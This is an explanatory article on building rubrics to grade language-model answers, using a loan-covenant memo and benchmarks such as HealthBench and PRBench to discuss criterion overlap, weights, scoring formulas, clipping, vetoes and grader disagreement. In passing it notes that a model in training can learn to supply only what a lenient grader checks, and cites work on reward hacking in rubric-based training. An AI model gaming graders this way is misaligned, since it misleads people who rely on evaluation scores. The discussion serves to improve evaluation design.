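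These anchors are quite loose, however. Graders can use them to choose a band, but the lowest band covers six different marks. A report that only lists concepts could get 5 out of 10 on every sub-dimension, and so half marks overall. This may partly explain why the scores are so bunched. On the English tasks, 19 systems earned rubric scores between 50 and 82. The research model Tongyi DeepResearch correctly answered only one of the benchmark's 40 short English questions with checkable answers, yet its reports scored 58. Report writing is a different skill, and Li and colleagues deliberately made the short questions hard, but 58 still seems generous.

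A scale with fewer levels, each with its own description, leaves less room for this. For the Tarn memo, a credit officer could grade the reasoning like this:

- 2 points: Explains why the agreement rules out the add-back, and why the director therefore can't certify that Tarn complies.
- 1 point: Says that the agreement rules out the add-back, but doesn't connect this to the certificate.
- 0 points: Gives a ratio or a conclusion with no reason.

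*RubriX* (2026), which proposes a faster kind of grader, notes that an ordinary model grader rereads all the level descriptions (the anchors) for every judgement, so more or longer descriptions require more computation.

Anchors also don't make experts agree. Li and colleagues had 25 experts score reports on 15 tasks, after excluding samples where the experts showed no consensus at all. The experts' totals still differed by an average of 15.4 points out of 100, or about one point per sub-dimension. Model graders differed from the experts by 12.2 points and from each other by only 5.8. Li and colleagues call the models' agreement "super-human scoring stability", but graders can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

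Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found signs of this. They ran model graders on seven sets of answers that people had marked on graded scales. In all seven, the model graders agreed with each other more than with the people.

In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, model graders agreed with people more often on yes-or-no criteria than on scales. Three inexpensive models gave the same mark as people 70% to 80% of the time on yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and HealthBench replies, but only 14% to 30% of the time on essays by language learners, which were marked on a scale. People also had trouble agreeing on the essays, and a single human rater matched the rounded average of the others 51% of the time. The models also tended to give lower marks than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have shared conventions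 that nobody wrote down. Written anchors would leave out any convention that their writer hadn't noticed.

These figures exaggerate the difference, because exact matches are harder to get when there are more marks to choose from. Random guessing would match half of the yes-or-no marks, but only a fifth of the marks on a five-level scale. The same problem affects a smaller test in *Autorubric*, a software framework for grading with rubrics (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, a model grader matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one yes-or-no criterion and 38% to 58% of the time on four graded ones, where it was within one step 85% to 93% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a single yes-or-no criterion can't show which format is more reliable in general.

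### One mistake, several penalties

The six narrow criteria for Tarn solve the problem of vague marks but create a different one. C1 covers the 4.5 ratio, C2 the breach, C3 the 15 days to cure it, C4 the rejected add-back and C5 the advice to tell the lender. C6 deducts points if the memo says that Tarn complies. Suppose each criterion is worth one point, so a perfect memo scores 5.

One memo accepts the add-back and concludes that Tarn complies, but as a precaution it mentions the 15 days and suggests calling the lender before signing. It fails C1, C2 and C4 and triggers C6. Even if the grader accepts the precaution as enough for C3 and C5, the memo scores 2 − 1 = 1. Another memo gets the ratio and the breach right but omits the 15 days and the lender, and it scores 3. The first memo loses four points for a single mistake, while the second loses two for two unrelated omissions.

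The ranking is right in this case, because the first memo could lead the director to sign a false certificate. But the credit officer never decided that a memo should lose four points for accepting the add-back. The penalty was that large because she happened to write the same requirement in four ways. If she added "States that EBITDA is $40 million", the penalty would be five points.

A physician-written HealthBench rubric that Dhole and Agichtein reprint has the same problem. The user is in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit, and asks what to do if there are complications. Four positive criteria, worth 37 of the 75 positive points, are largely about getting help or reaching a better-equipped facility. A fifth criterion deducts 10 points if the answer doesn't advise calling for help and preparing for transfer. An otherwise perfect answer that omits all this scores 75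 − 37 − 10 = 28 out of 75. Transfer probably deserves a lot of weight, but a single heavily weighted criterion would have made that choice visible.

Long lists can also contain contradictory criteria. The same rubric awards 7 points for saying that light pressure, among other things, may help a prolonged labour progress, but deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. An answer could easily meet both criteria.

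The usual remedy is a rule against overlapping criteria, but instructions often encourage overlap as well. The prompt that *Chasing the Tail* (2025) uses to generate rubrics with a model requires criteria that don't overlap. But it also calls for a criterion for each supporting detail, because each approaches the answer from "a slightly different angle". This can easily produce several criteria about the same fact.

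Some overlap is useful because it shows what went wrong. A memo with an arithmetic slip fails C1 alone, and one that reaches 4.5 without explaining why fails C4 alone. If the officer merged the criteria, she would lose that information. She could instead keep both and give each a smaller weight, so that a memo that fails the whole group loses about as many points as the mistake deserves.

### Asking for too much at once

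Merging also makes the grade depend on the grader. Suppose the officer replaces C1 to C4 with one compound criterion worth four points:

> Explains that the agreement does not allow the add-back, gives the ratio as 4.5, concludes that Tarn has breached the cap, and states that Tarn has 15 days to cure the breach.

A memo says: "The agreement doesn't permit the add-back, so debt is 4.5 times EBITDA and Tarn has breached its cap. Tell the lender before you sign." It never mentions the 15 days.

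| Version of the rubric | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| C1 to C4 as four criteria | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| C1 to C4 as one compound criterion | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Both graders read the memo correctly and noticed the same omission. They disagree only about whether three parts out of four count as "met". With C5 included, the strict grader gives the memo 1 out of 5 and the lenient one gives it 5 out of 5. A model in training can also learn to supply only the parts that a lenient grader looks for.

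The officer could write "all of the following" to make every grader strict, but then the memo would score 0 on this criterion, the same as a memo that got everything wrong. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends splitting most criteria that contain the word "and". Its example is a criterion that requires an answer to name George Washington as the first US president and mention his two terms. "And" is fine when the parts are useless separately, as with a drug's dose and its unit.

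### One grading call or many

Splitting criteria means more work for the grader. Grading one model's answers to PRBench, a law and finance benchmark, takes 19,356 calls if each call covers one criterion and 1,100 if each covers the whole rubric.

In the *Decision Models* paper, Rao and Callison-Burch graded the same 5,003 answer-criterion pairs both one criterion at a time and with all of an answer's criteria in one call. The answers had about five criteria each, so grading one at a time took roughly five times as many calls, but the cost rose by much less. This is probably because the grader writes a verdict for every criterion either way, and output usually costs more than input. The extra cost could be larger with PRBench's 18 criteria per task.

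The main argument for grading each criterion in a separate call is the halo effect, where a grader that has just marked the ratio as correct may score the advice that follows more generously. Separate calls also make grading easier for a cheap model. Dhole and Agichtein used a small model with one criterion per prompt and noted that a larger one might be necessary to grade all the criteria at once.

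The evidence that separate calls are more accurate is weaker than their popularity suggests. Rao and Callison-Burch mainly asked whether cheaper classifiers could replace language models as graders, and their answers were the same with separate calls and a single call. This suggests the choice isn't decisive, but it doesn't show which is better. ICBCBench puts all the sub-dimensions in one call to a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and requires it to record the evidence and shortcomings for each before giving a score, which may limit the halo effect.

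Grading in a single call might even be better for judging completeness. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang in which graders that used a detailed rubric to give one overall judgement beat graders that checked one item at a time on tasks where completeness mattered. A grader that only checks whether the memo mentions the 15 days doesn't check for gaps elsewhere.

### Coverage without reasoning

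A long list of facts can also reward the wrong kind of answer. This memo would earn full marks on C1 to C5:

> Ratio: 4.5. Cap breached. Cure period: 15 days. Add-back not allowed. Tell lender before signing.

From this memo, the director would learn what to do but not why, and couldn't defend the decision to the managers who proposed the add-back. Adding more facts to the rubric would only reward memos that list more facts. The graded reasoning criterion helps because it gives this memo at most 1 of 2 points. ICBCBench handles the same problem by instructing the grader to give no credit for merely mentioning a concept.

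Longer rubrics may also be harder to apply consistently. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Huynh and colleagues in which excessive complexity reduced agreement between human and model graders, while representative examples increased it. A rubric writer with limited time might do better to add a sample answer than more criteria.

### What to write for four kinds of task

For an essay, a few graded criteria make more sense than a list of facts, because two good essays on the same topic may share almost no facts. Each level of a criterion needs its own description, ideally with a marked example essay, since examples can show conventions that the descriptions miss. Model graders did badly on the learner essays, so the rubric writer should compare model graders' marks with human marks before using those graders. Choosing the better of two essays may work better than either graded criteria or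 a list of facts.

A memo like Tarn's has a few facts that must be right, so C1 to C4 should stay separate. C2 and C6 penalise nearly the same mistake, so the officer should set their weights together. She should add the reasoning scale and can stop there, because criteria for the memo's tone and layout would mostly give bad memos easy points.

Grading a medical answer requires yes-or-no criteria written for the particular patient, because general advice can sound safe while missing what matters. Shared criteria are still useful for situations that recur, such as when to send someone to hospital. Physicians also need to write negative criteria for dangerous advice. They should check that these don't repeat the positive ones, since they are most likely to list the most serious danger several times.

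In financial analysis, how narrow the criteria should be depends on what the client wants. If the task is a calculation, the writer should include criteria for the final figure and for the intermediate figures that any sound method would produce. Graded dimensions are more suitable for a long research report, but the writer should add yes-or-no checks on the key figures. Otherwise a well-organised, thorough report can get more than half marks even if it is wrong.

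## Setting weights and computing the score

The credit officer has to decide how much each of the six criteria for the Tarn memo should count. If they all counted equally, a memo could make up for missing the breach by suggesting a call to the lender. Giving the breach a higher weight means a memo that misses it needs more points from other criteria to make up the loss. A formula then combines the weights and the grader's marks into one score.

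### Choosing a label before a number

PRBench's experts gave each criterion a whole-number weight from −10 to 10, excluding 0. They first chose one of six severity levels, each with its own range of weights, and then chose the number. The last column shows where the credit officer might put her criteria.

| Level | Weight | Meaning | Tarn criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically Important | 8 to 10 | The answer fails without it | C1, ratio of 4.5 (+9); C2, breach (+10) |
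| Important | 4 to 7 | Makes the answer clearly better, but isn't strictly required | C3, 15 days (+6); C4, no add-back (+5) |
| Slightly Important | 1 to 3 | Nice to have | C5, tell the lender (+3) |
| Slightly Detrimental | −1 to −3 | A minor flaw or tangent | none |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | A significant error in a generally valid answer | none |
| Critically Detrimental | −8 to −10 | Makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical | C6, says Tarn complies (−10) |

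Akyürek and colleagues chose this order to reduce noise and inconsistency. Two lawyers who both think a point is essential might write 6 and 10 if asked only for a number. Choosing a level is more concrete because they have to decide whether the answer would fail without the point. If they agree on that, their numbers can differ by three points at most. They can still disagree about the level, and another adviser might call C5 critically important. The experts who checked PRBench's finished criteria judged their accuracy and relevance, so we can't tell from their approval whether they would have chosen the same weights.

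A criterion's numeric weight sometimes gives no information beyond its label. In one of PRBench's sample finance rubrics, the first eight criteria all have weights of 10 or 7, the highest values in their labels' ranges.

*GAPS* (2025), a clinical benchmark that derives its criteria from medical guidelines, objects that HealthBench's physicians set weights without a transparent reason for ranking one point above another. Written definitions like PRBench's partly address this, because a reader can check a criterion against the definition of its level.

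Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, skipped the second step and gave each label a fixed weight: Essential 1.0, Important 0.7, Optional 0.3 and Pitfall 0.9. Language models wrote these rubrics from reference answers, so experts didn't choose the labels. A pitfall is a common mistake, but its weight is positive because the criterion is supposed to describe avoiding the mistake, as in "The response avoids misinformation".

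Their published examples don't follow this rule consistently. The pitfall criterion in a chemistry rubric requires the answer to avoid a certain false assumption, so meeting it is good. The one in a medical rubric begins "Does not mention the risks", so meeting it is bad. If both weights have the same sign, one criterion will reward a mistake or penalize avoiding one.

### Turning marks into a score

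As in the reward formula, w is a criterion's weight and s is the grader's mark, 1 or 0. The points earned, E, are the sum of w × s over all the criteria. P is the sum of the positive weights, which is the most that an answer can earn. The basic formula is:

score = E / P, clipped to between 0 and 1

Clipping turns any result below 0 into 0. For Tarn, P is 9 + 10 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 33.

Answer A gives the ratio, concludes that Tarn has breached the cap and advises telling the lender. It omits the 15 days and doesn't explain why the add-back is invalid. It meets C1, C2 and C5, so it earns 22 points and scores 22/33 = 0.67.

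Answer B is the earlier memo that says Tarn complies but mentions the 15 days and the lender as a precaution. It meets C3 and C5 and triggers C6, so it earns 6 + 3 − 10 = −1 point. Its score is −1/33, which clipping raises to 0.

A second formula also gives credit for avoiding faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it like this:

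score = (G + V) / (P + N)

G is the points earned on positive criteria. N is the sum of the negative weights with their minus signs removed, and V is the same sum for only the faults the answer avoided. N is 10 for Tarn, so Answer A scores (22 + 10) / 43 = 0.74 and Answer B scores (9 + 0) / 43 = 0.21. The second formula made no difference in the paper's experiments because all the weights in the data were positive.

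PRBench's min-normalised score looks like a third option:

score = (E − L) / (P − L)

L is the lowest number of points an answer could get, which is the sum of the negative weights, or 0 if there are none. For Tarn, L is −10, so Answer A scores (22 + 10) / (33 + 10) = 32/43, and Answer B scores (−1 + 10) / 43 = 9/43, the same as before. The two formulas always give the same result because L is −N and adding N to E gives G + V.

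Akyürek and colleagues use this version to compare models by category, such as legal accuracy. On some tasks a category contains only negative criteria, so P is 0 and E / P is undefined. The min-normalised score also doesn't depend on how the writer phrases a fault. If the officer replaced C6 with "Does not state that Tarn complies", worth +10, the basic formula's scores would also rise to 0.74 and 0.21.

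The drawback is that an empty page scores 10/43 = 0.23, slightly more than Answer B, because it avoids the one listed fault. It's reasonable to rank a blank page above a memo that could lead to a false certificate, but 0.23 is a strange score for writing nothing. PRBench's headline results use E / P.

Using the four labels from *Rubrics as Rewards* would barely change the result. Suppose C1 and C2 are Essential, C3 and C4 Important, C5 Optional and C6 a pitfall to avoid. Answer A then scores 3.2/4.6 = 0.70 and Answer B scores 1.0/4.6 = 0.22.

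Dividing by the total also makes weights comparable only within one task. C2 is worth 30% of the available points for Tarn, while a 10-point criterion is worth 13% in the HealthBench rubric about a woman in labour, which has 75 positive points.

### What clipping hides

Answer B and an empty page both score 0 after clipping. A one-line memo containing only "Tarn complies with its cap" scores −10/33, or −0.30, which clipping also raises to 0. The clipped scores therefore don't distinguish a useless memo from a dangerous one.

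A benchmark's average score depends on whether scores are clipped before or after averaging. Suppose a model writes Answer A for one task and something as bad as the one-line memo for another. If each score is clipped first, the average is (0.67 + 0) / 2 = 0.33. If only the average is clipped, it's (0.67 − 0.30) / 2 = 0.18, because the dangerous answer's negative score is included.

Published accounts disagree about whether HealthBench clips each answer's score or only the average. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) prints code that clips each answer's score, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) clips only the average. The second account is probably right, since Akyürek and colleagues also clip the average and say they are following HealthBench. Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* software clips each answer's score by default, so its average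 for the same marks could be higher than if it clipped only the average.

Clipping also changes what a model learns in training. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, use E / P as the reward without clipping it, so a bad answer can have a negative reward. Like the method used on the three Marlow memos, their algorithm compares each reward with the average for its group of answers, but it then divides the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from an answer. Here is a group of three Tarn memos:

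| Memo | Reward, unclipped | Advantage | Reward, clipped | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.67 | 1.36 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| Answer B | −0.03 | −0.35 | 0 | −0.71 |
| One-line memo | −0.30 | −1.01 | 0 | −0.71 |

Without clipping, training pushes much harder against the one-line memo than against Answer B, but clipping makes it push equally hard against both. If every memo in the group scored below 0, clipping would give them all the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

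The second formula produces the same advantages as the unclipped rewards. For any one rubric, it only shifts and rescales E / P, and the algorithm cancels both changes. So for this kind of training, whether to clip matters more than which of the two formulas is used.

### When one mistake should sink the memo

Suppose another memo gives the ratio as 4.5, explains that the agreement excludes the add-back, says that Tarn would have 15 days to cure any breach and advises calling the lender. But it never says whether Tarn has breached the cap. It earns 9 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 23 points and scores 0.70, higher than Answer A's 0.67.

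The officer labelled C2 critically important, which means a memo without it fails. But under a weighted sum, a memo that misses C2 loses 10 points, fewer than the 11 Answer A lost by missing C3 and C4. She can't raise C2's weight because 10 is the maximum.

Some benchmarks therefore let certain criteria veto an answer. *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice problems in professional work without a prompt to look for them, sorts criteria into mandatory, good-to-have and ideal. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores 0. Otherwise:

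score = 0.40 + 0.35 × g + 0.25 × i

Here g is the share of good-to-have criteria that the answer meets, and i is the share of ideal ones. *KWBench* gives 0 to an answer that fails a mandatory criterion, arguing that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well the analyst explains it. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, uses the same rule.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, uses both a veto and a cap. A submission scores 0 if it breaks a "gate", such as the requirement to leave the project's own tests untouched. Failing a "blocker" only caps the score, for example at 0.60. This table applies a cap and a veto to the two memos, treating C1 and C2 as mandatory, C3 and C4 as good-to-have and C5 as ideal.

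| Rule | Answer A | Hedged memo |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Weighted sum, capped at 0.60 if C1 or C2 fails | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| *KWBench* formula | 0.65 | 0 |

Both rules put Answer A first, but the veto treats the hedged memo like the one that tells the director to sign. That seems too harsh, since the hedged memo has the right ratio and advice. I'd use the cap for C2 and keep the veto for C6.

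Vetoes also make grading errors have a larger effect on the score. Suppose a grader marks each criterion correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent. With two mandatory criteria, it would wrongly give a perfect memo 0 about 19% of the time. Under the weighted sum, wrongly failing C2 would only lower the memo's score to 0.70. *Bank-World* lets software checks overrule the model grader, but only to fail an answer, so they can't correct a grader that is too harsh.

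Partial credit also helps separate weak models. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, four models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their attempts, so pass-or-fail scoring would have made them look almost identical. A veto that most answers fail causes a similar problem in training, because it leaves little to compare within a group. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a veto anyway, with some tolerance. The reward is 0 if the answer scores below half on any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum.

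None of these rules deals with the 9 points Answer B gets for the 15 days and the call to the lender, both of which concern a breach that Answer B says hasn't happened. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a graph of which criteria depend on which others, and uses it to adjust each criterion's score before adding them up. For a six-item rubric, it would be simpler to rewrite C3 to require the memo to say there is a breach to cure.

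### Asking the grader for one score

So far, the grader has marked each criterion and a program has added up the points. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. In their implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric, with its labels, and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1. Aggregation can still be explicit when all the criteria are in one call, because the grader may return a separate mark for each.

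Implicit aggregation needs no numerical weights or veto rules. The grader can see that the hedged memo avoids the question, or that Answer B's advice contradicts its conclusion, and lower the rating. But it has the same weakness as the single score of 7 for the Marlow memo. If the hedged memo gets a 6, the officer can't tell how much it lost for missing C2. Gunjal and colleagues prompted the grader to consider all the criteria "holistically" but didn't specify how much an Essential criterion should outweigh an Optional one. Two graders could rank the same memos differently for that reason alone.

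Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights gave them more control but could be brittle, and that models trained with implicit aggregation performed better overall. For a benchmark, I think being able to trace each point is worth the brittleness.

### How much the weights matter

If the officer gave C6 minus one point and every other criterion one point, Answer A would score 3/5, the hedged memo 4/5 and Answer B 1/5. With her weights, the scores are 0.67, 0.70 and 0, but the ranking is the same.

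Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, tested how often weights change which answer wins. They used six sets of answer pairs labelled with the preferred answer, and kept the criteria and the grader's marks the same. They compared equal weights, weights that GPT-4.1 assigned directly, and weights from their own method, in which GPT-4.1 decides which criterion in each possible pair matters more and an algorithm turns its choices into weights. The table shows how often the preferred answer got the higher score, with ties counting as half.

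| Set of answer pairs | Equal weights | Direct weights | Weights from pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

Direct weights barely helped, and on two sets they were worse than equal weights. The pairwise method gained between 1.3 and 4.2 percentage points. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose two of the method's settings separately for each set. Some of the gain may also come from breaking ties, which are common when every criterion is worth the same. The pairwise method also needs many questions for long rubrics. With 18 criteria, it takes 306 questions per task, and more if the choices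 contradict each other.

The same test offers some support for choosing labels before numbers. When GPT-4.1 used the labels from *Rubrics as Rewards* instead of assigning numbers directly, accuracy was higher on five of the six sets. This result comes from a language model, but experts may find it just as hard to choose consistent numbers.

Another method they tested gives less weight to criteria that tend to be met together, and it did best among the existing methods. So part of the benefit of weighting may come from correcting for overlap like that between C1, C2 and C4. But *From Structure to Validity* (2026) tried the same method with fixed criteria and marks and found no consistent improvement. It started from weights of 1 to 5 rather than equal weights, which may have left less to gain. Weighting also brought no clear benefit in training. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 38.8% on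 a sample of HealthBench when they trained it without the importance labels and 37.2% with them, a difference too small to mean much.

All these weights came from language models. Experts might set better ones, especially in medicine, where Yang, Pan and colleagues warn that a model may not know which criteria matter. PRBench would be a good place to test this, since its weights are public and anyone with the grader's marks can recompute the ranking of its 20 models with equal weights. I suspect few models would change places, because differences on single tasks would partly cancel out across all 1,100.

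An expert can also check weights against their own judgement. Rao and Callison-Burch had teaching assistants' scores for 1,240 answers to chemistry exam questions but not the weights behind them, so they used regression to find the weights that best reproduced the scores. On three of the four questions, the fitted weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores, and most were close to whole numbers. The assistants were probably adding up points from a fixed scheme, which would explain the good fit.

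The credit officer could give a few dozen Tarn memos an overall score and run the same regression. If it gave C5 a weight of 8 rather than 3, she would know that she cares more about calling the lender than her weights reflect. She would need some memos that meet C1 but fail C2 or C4, because the regression can't separate the effects of criteria that memos always meet or fail together.

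## Ambiguous wording and disagreement among experts

The credit officer's criterion C5 gives a memo points if it advises telling the lender before signing the certificate. Suppose a colleague agrees that C5 belongs in the rubric, but the two disagree on whether it is met by a memo that ends, "You may want to speak to your bank about this." The officer marks C5 as not met because the memo doesn't say to call before signing. Her colleague marks it as met because the director hasn't signed yet and would presumably act on the advice now.

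### Approving a criterion and applying it

Experts endorsed 93.9% of PRBench's criteria, which measures agreement on the criteria themselves. To measure agreement on how to apply them, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts mark whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion on 101 tasks, and the kappa between them was only 0.589. If they marked between 50% and 70% of the criteria as met, that kappa corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 79% to 83%.

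Both figures can be right because the experts were doing different jobs. An expert approving a criterion checks that it is well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task. An expert grading an answer also has to decide whether a sentence comes close enough to the criterion, which the model had never seen when it wrote the sentence.

The figures are also on different scales, since 93.9% is a raw percentage and kappa corrects for chance agreement. Converting the 93.9% to a kappa wouldn't help, because the author of a criterion presumably always approves of it. The agreement expected by chance would then also be 93.9%, and kappa would be 0. The 93.9% is better read as an approval rate. Approving a criterion is also easier than writing one, because a lawyer can accept a colleague's criterion as relevant even if she wouldn't have thought of it herself. With about 18 criteria per task, the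 6.1% that were rejected come to about one per task on average.

### Where physicians' disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 HealthBench judgements by 186 physicians. These cover 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer graded on one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

That rate isn't unusual for medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists reading breast biopsies, who reached 75.3% concordance overall and 48% on borderline samples. The physicians' raw agreement of 77.5% is close to the estimate for PRBench's experts. The physicians' kappa would be lower, at about 0.36, partly because they marked 77% of the criteria as met.

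The researchers then divided the variance in the marks among three sources. The total variance is about 0.18 when "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0.

| Source | Share of variance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians mark more generously than others |
| Case | 81.8% | Everything specific to one answer and one criterion |

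The 2.4% means that harsh or lenient physicians account for little of the disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual marking patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Medical specialty didn't explain much either. Disagreement was somewhat more common in ophthalmology (25.0%) than in family medicine (20.8%), but no two specialties differed statistically significantly.

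Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% as noise in how individual physicians judge individual cases. That probably overstates the noise, because their statistical model has no separate term for the answer's quality. If two physicians both fail a bad answer and both pass a good one, the difference between the answers adds to the 81.8% even though the physicians agreed. A rough correction uses the 22.5% disagreement rate. For yes-or-no marks, the variance due to disagreement between two people is half the rate at which they disagree, or 0.225 / 2 = 0.11, which is about 62% of the total variance of 0.18. So about 20 percentage points of the 81.8% probably reflect differences between answers that the physicians agreed about.

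The researchers also estimated that the criterion being graded explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the method. This suggests that rewriting HealthBench's criteria would remove only a small part of the disagreement. However, the analysis covers only the 34 shared "consensus" criteria, and physicians had probably already removed badly worded ones, so wording could matter much more in a first draft.

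### Value judgements, borderline answers and missing facts

Some criteria require a value judgement, such as whether an explanation is appropriate, while others concern a fact. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort the parts of each criterion into factual, procedural and value-laden ("normative") ones. Physicians disagreed more often on criteria with a larger share of value-laden parts, but that share explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. The length of the criterion and of the answer had no significant effect. The measure is crude, since the three models' estimates of the value-laden share ranged from 71% to 91%.

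Physicians disagreed more often about middling answers than about clearly good ones. Borgohain and Mariathas used the share of "met" marks as a measure of quality. Where that share was above 94%, physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases, and where it was below half, they disagreed on 38.5%. In the fitted curve, disagreement falls again for the worst answers. Part of this pattern arises because the researchers calculated quality from the same marks that show the disagreement. When they left each case out of its own quality measure, quality explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

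In a separate process, HealthBench's physicians had tagged the uncertainty in some conversations as reducible, because the user left something out or wrote ambiguously, or irreducible, because medicine doesn't have a firm answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 cases with these tags.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
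| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing or unclear information more than doubled the odds of disagreement among physicians, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. One plausible reason is that physicians know a good answer to an unsettled question should say that it is unsettled. When a fact is missing, they may make different assumptions about it. For example, one physician might imagine an elderly patient and fail an answer that another, imagining a student, would pass.

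Graders of the Tarn memo would probably disagree in the same way if the request left out the agreement's definition of EBITDA. Adding the definition would settle the disagreement better than any change to the criteria.

But even this factor explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. A statistical model that used the criterion's wording, the length of the answer and similar features could hardly predict which cases physicians would disagree on. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, it would pick the disputed one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

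Gaps in the data also limit what anyone can conclude. In 94.1% of cases, exactly two physicians graded the answer, so a dispute is nearly always one against one, and the data don't show which view most physicians would take. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from physicians who would mark the case differently on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsy twice agreed with their first reading only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas also had to infer the physicians' specialties from the cases they graded, so the finding on specialties is weak.

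### Rewriting a vague criterion

Although wording explains little of the disagreement in HealthBench, it is the part that a rubric writer can most easily fix. Lenders call a loan condition like Tarn's debt cap a covenant. Suppose the credit officer's first draft had a single criterion in place of C1 and C2:

> Discusses the covenant adequately.

An officer applying the word "adequately" must decide at least what the memo has to say about the covenant and how much detail is enough. One officer might take it to require a thorough discussion, and another the right conclusion. The table shows how they would mark three memos under this wording, and how both would mark them after the criterion is split into C1 (states that debt is 4.5 times EBITDA) and C2 (concludes that Tarn has breached the cap).

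| Memo | Officer who wants detail | Officer who wants the right conclusion | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains covenants for two paragraphs, then reports 4.0 and compliance | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| "Debt is 4.5 times EBITDA, so Tarn is in breach." | Not met | Met | Met | Met |
| "Tarn is over its cap." | Not met | Met | Not met | Met |

The officers disagreed about all three memos under the draft but have no reason to disagree under C1 and C2. To write criteria like these, the writer can ask graders who disagreed to point to the sentence that decided their mark. Each reason becomes its own criterion if the experts think it deserves points. Both graders should then mark the same memos again with the new wording, because a rewrite can introduce new ambiguities.

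The rewrite also reflects the second officer's view. It no longer rewards the detail the first officer wanted, so a one-line memo now earns full marks on both criteria. If detail matters, the rubric also needs either C4, on the add-back, or the graded scale for reasoning.

The experts' rules for Chen, Li and colleagues' legal benchmark exclude words like "adequately", because a criterion must not make the grader judge the "degree or extent" to which an answer meets it. Writers often follow this kind of rule by replacing the judgement with a number. One of PRBench's sample finance criteria, for a bank that wants to avoid running short of cash, requires "at least 3 numerical early warning triggers" and lists examples. Two graders will nearly always agree on whether an answer has three. But the criterion isn't fair, because an answer with two excellent triggers gets none of the 10 points, while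 one with three poor triggers gets all of them.

Negation causes a different kind of confusion. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does not ask the user follow-up questions. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave a small model grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, this criterion and a reply containing only follow-up questions. The grader's explanation correctly identified the failure, but the grader marked the criterion as met because it treated "met" as meaning that the fault was present. Scale's rule about phrasing faults would avoid this, because the criterion would read "Asks the user follow-up questions" with a negative weight.

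### Adding examples

Examples can also make a criterion clearer. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested this on school essays that people had already graded. They gave the original rubrics and edited versions to two model graders, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The edited versions added background on the essay task and three sample essays with high, medium and low scores, and the model graded each quality in a separate call.

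The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders order every pair of essays. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. With GPT-4o, the edits raised agreement with people on every quality, compared with grading all the qualities in one call. Tau rose from 0.439 to 0.554 for word choice in one set of essays, but only from 0.696 to 0.698 for content in another.

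With Llama, grading each criterion in a separate call seemed to matter more than providing examples, and the examples sometimes made agreement worse. The researchers also tested answers to everyday instructions, using examples from other instructions with different criteria. These examples barely helped, but separate calls raised GPT-4o's tau from 0.167 to 0.464. This is stronger evidence for grading one criterion at a time than Rao and Callison-Burch's tests provided, at least with these older models.

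People graded the essays with the original rubrics, and only the models saw the edited ones. The study therefore tests whether new wording helps a model grade as people did with the old wording, and it doesn't show that examples would make people agree with each other. Disagreement among people carried over to the model graders. On the instruction tasks, models agreed with the combined human score significantly more often when all three people had given the same overall rating.

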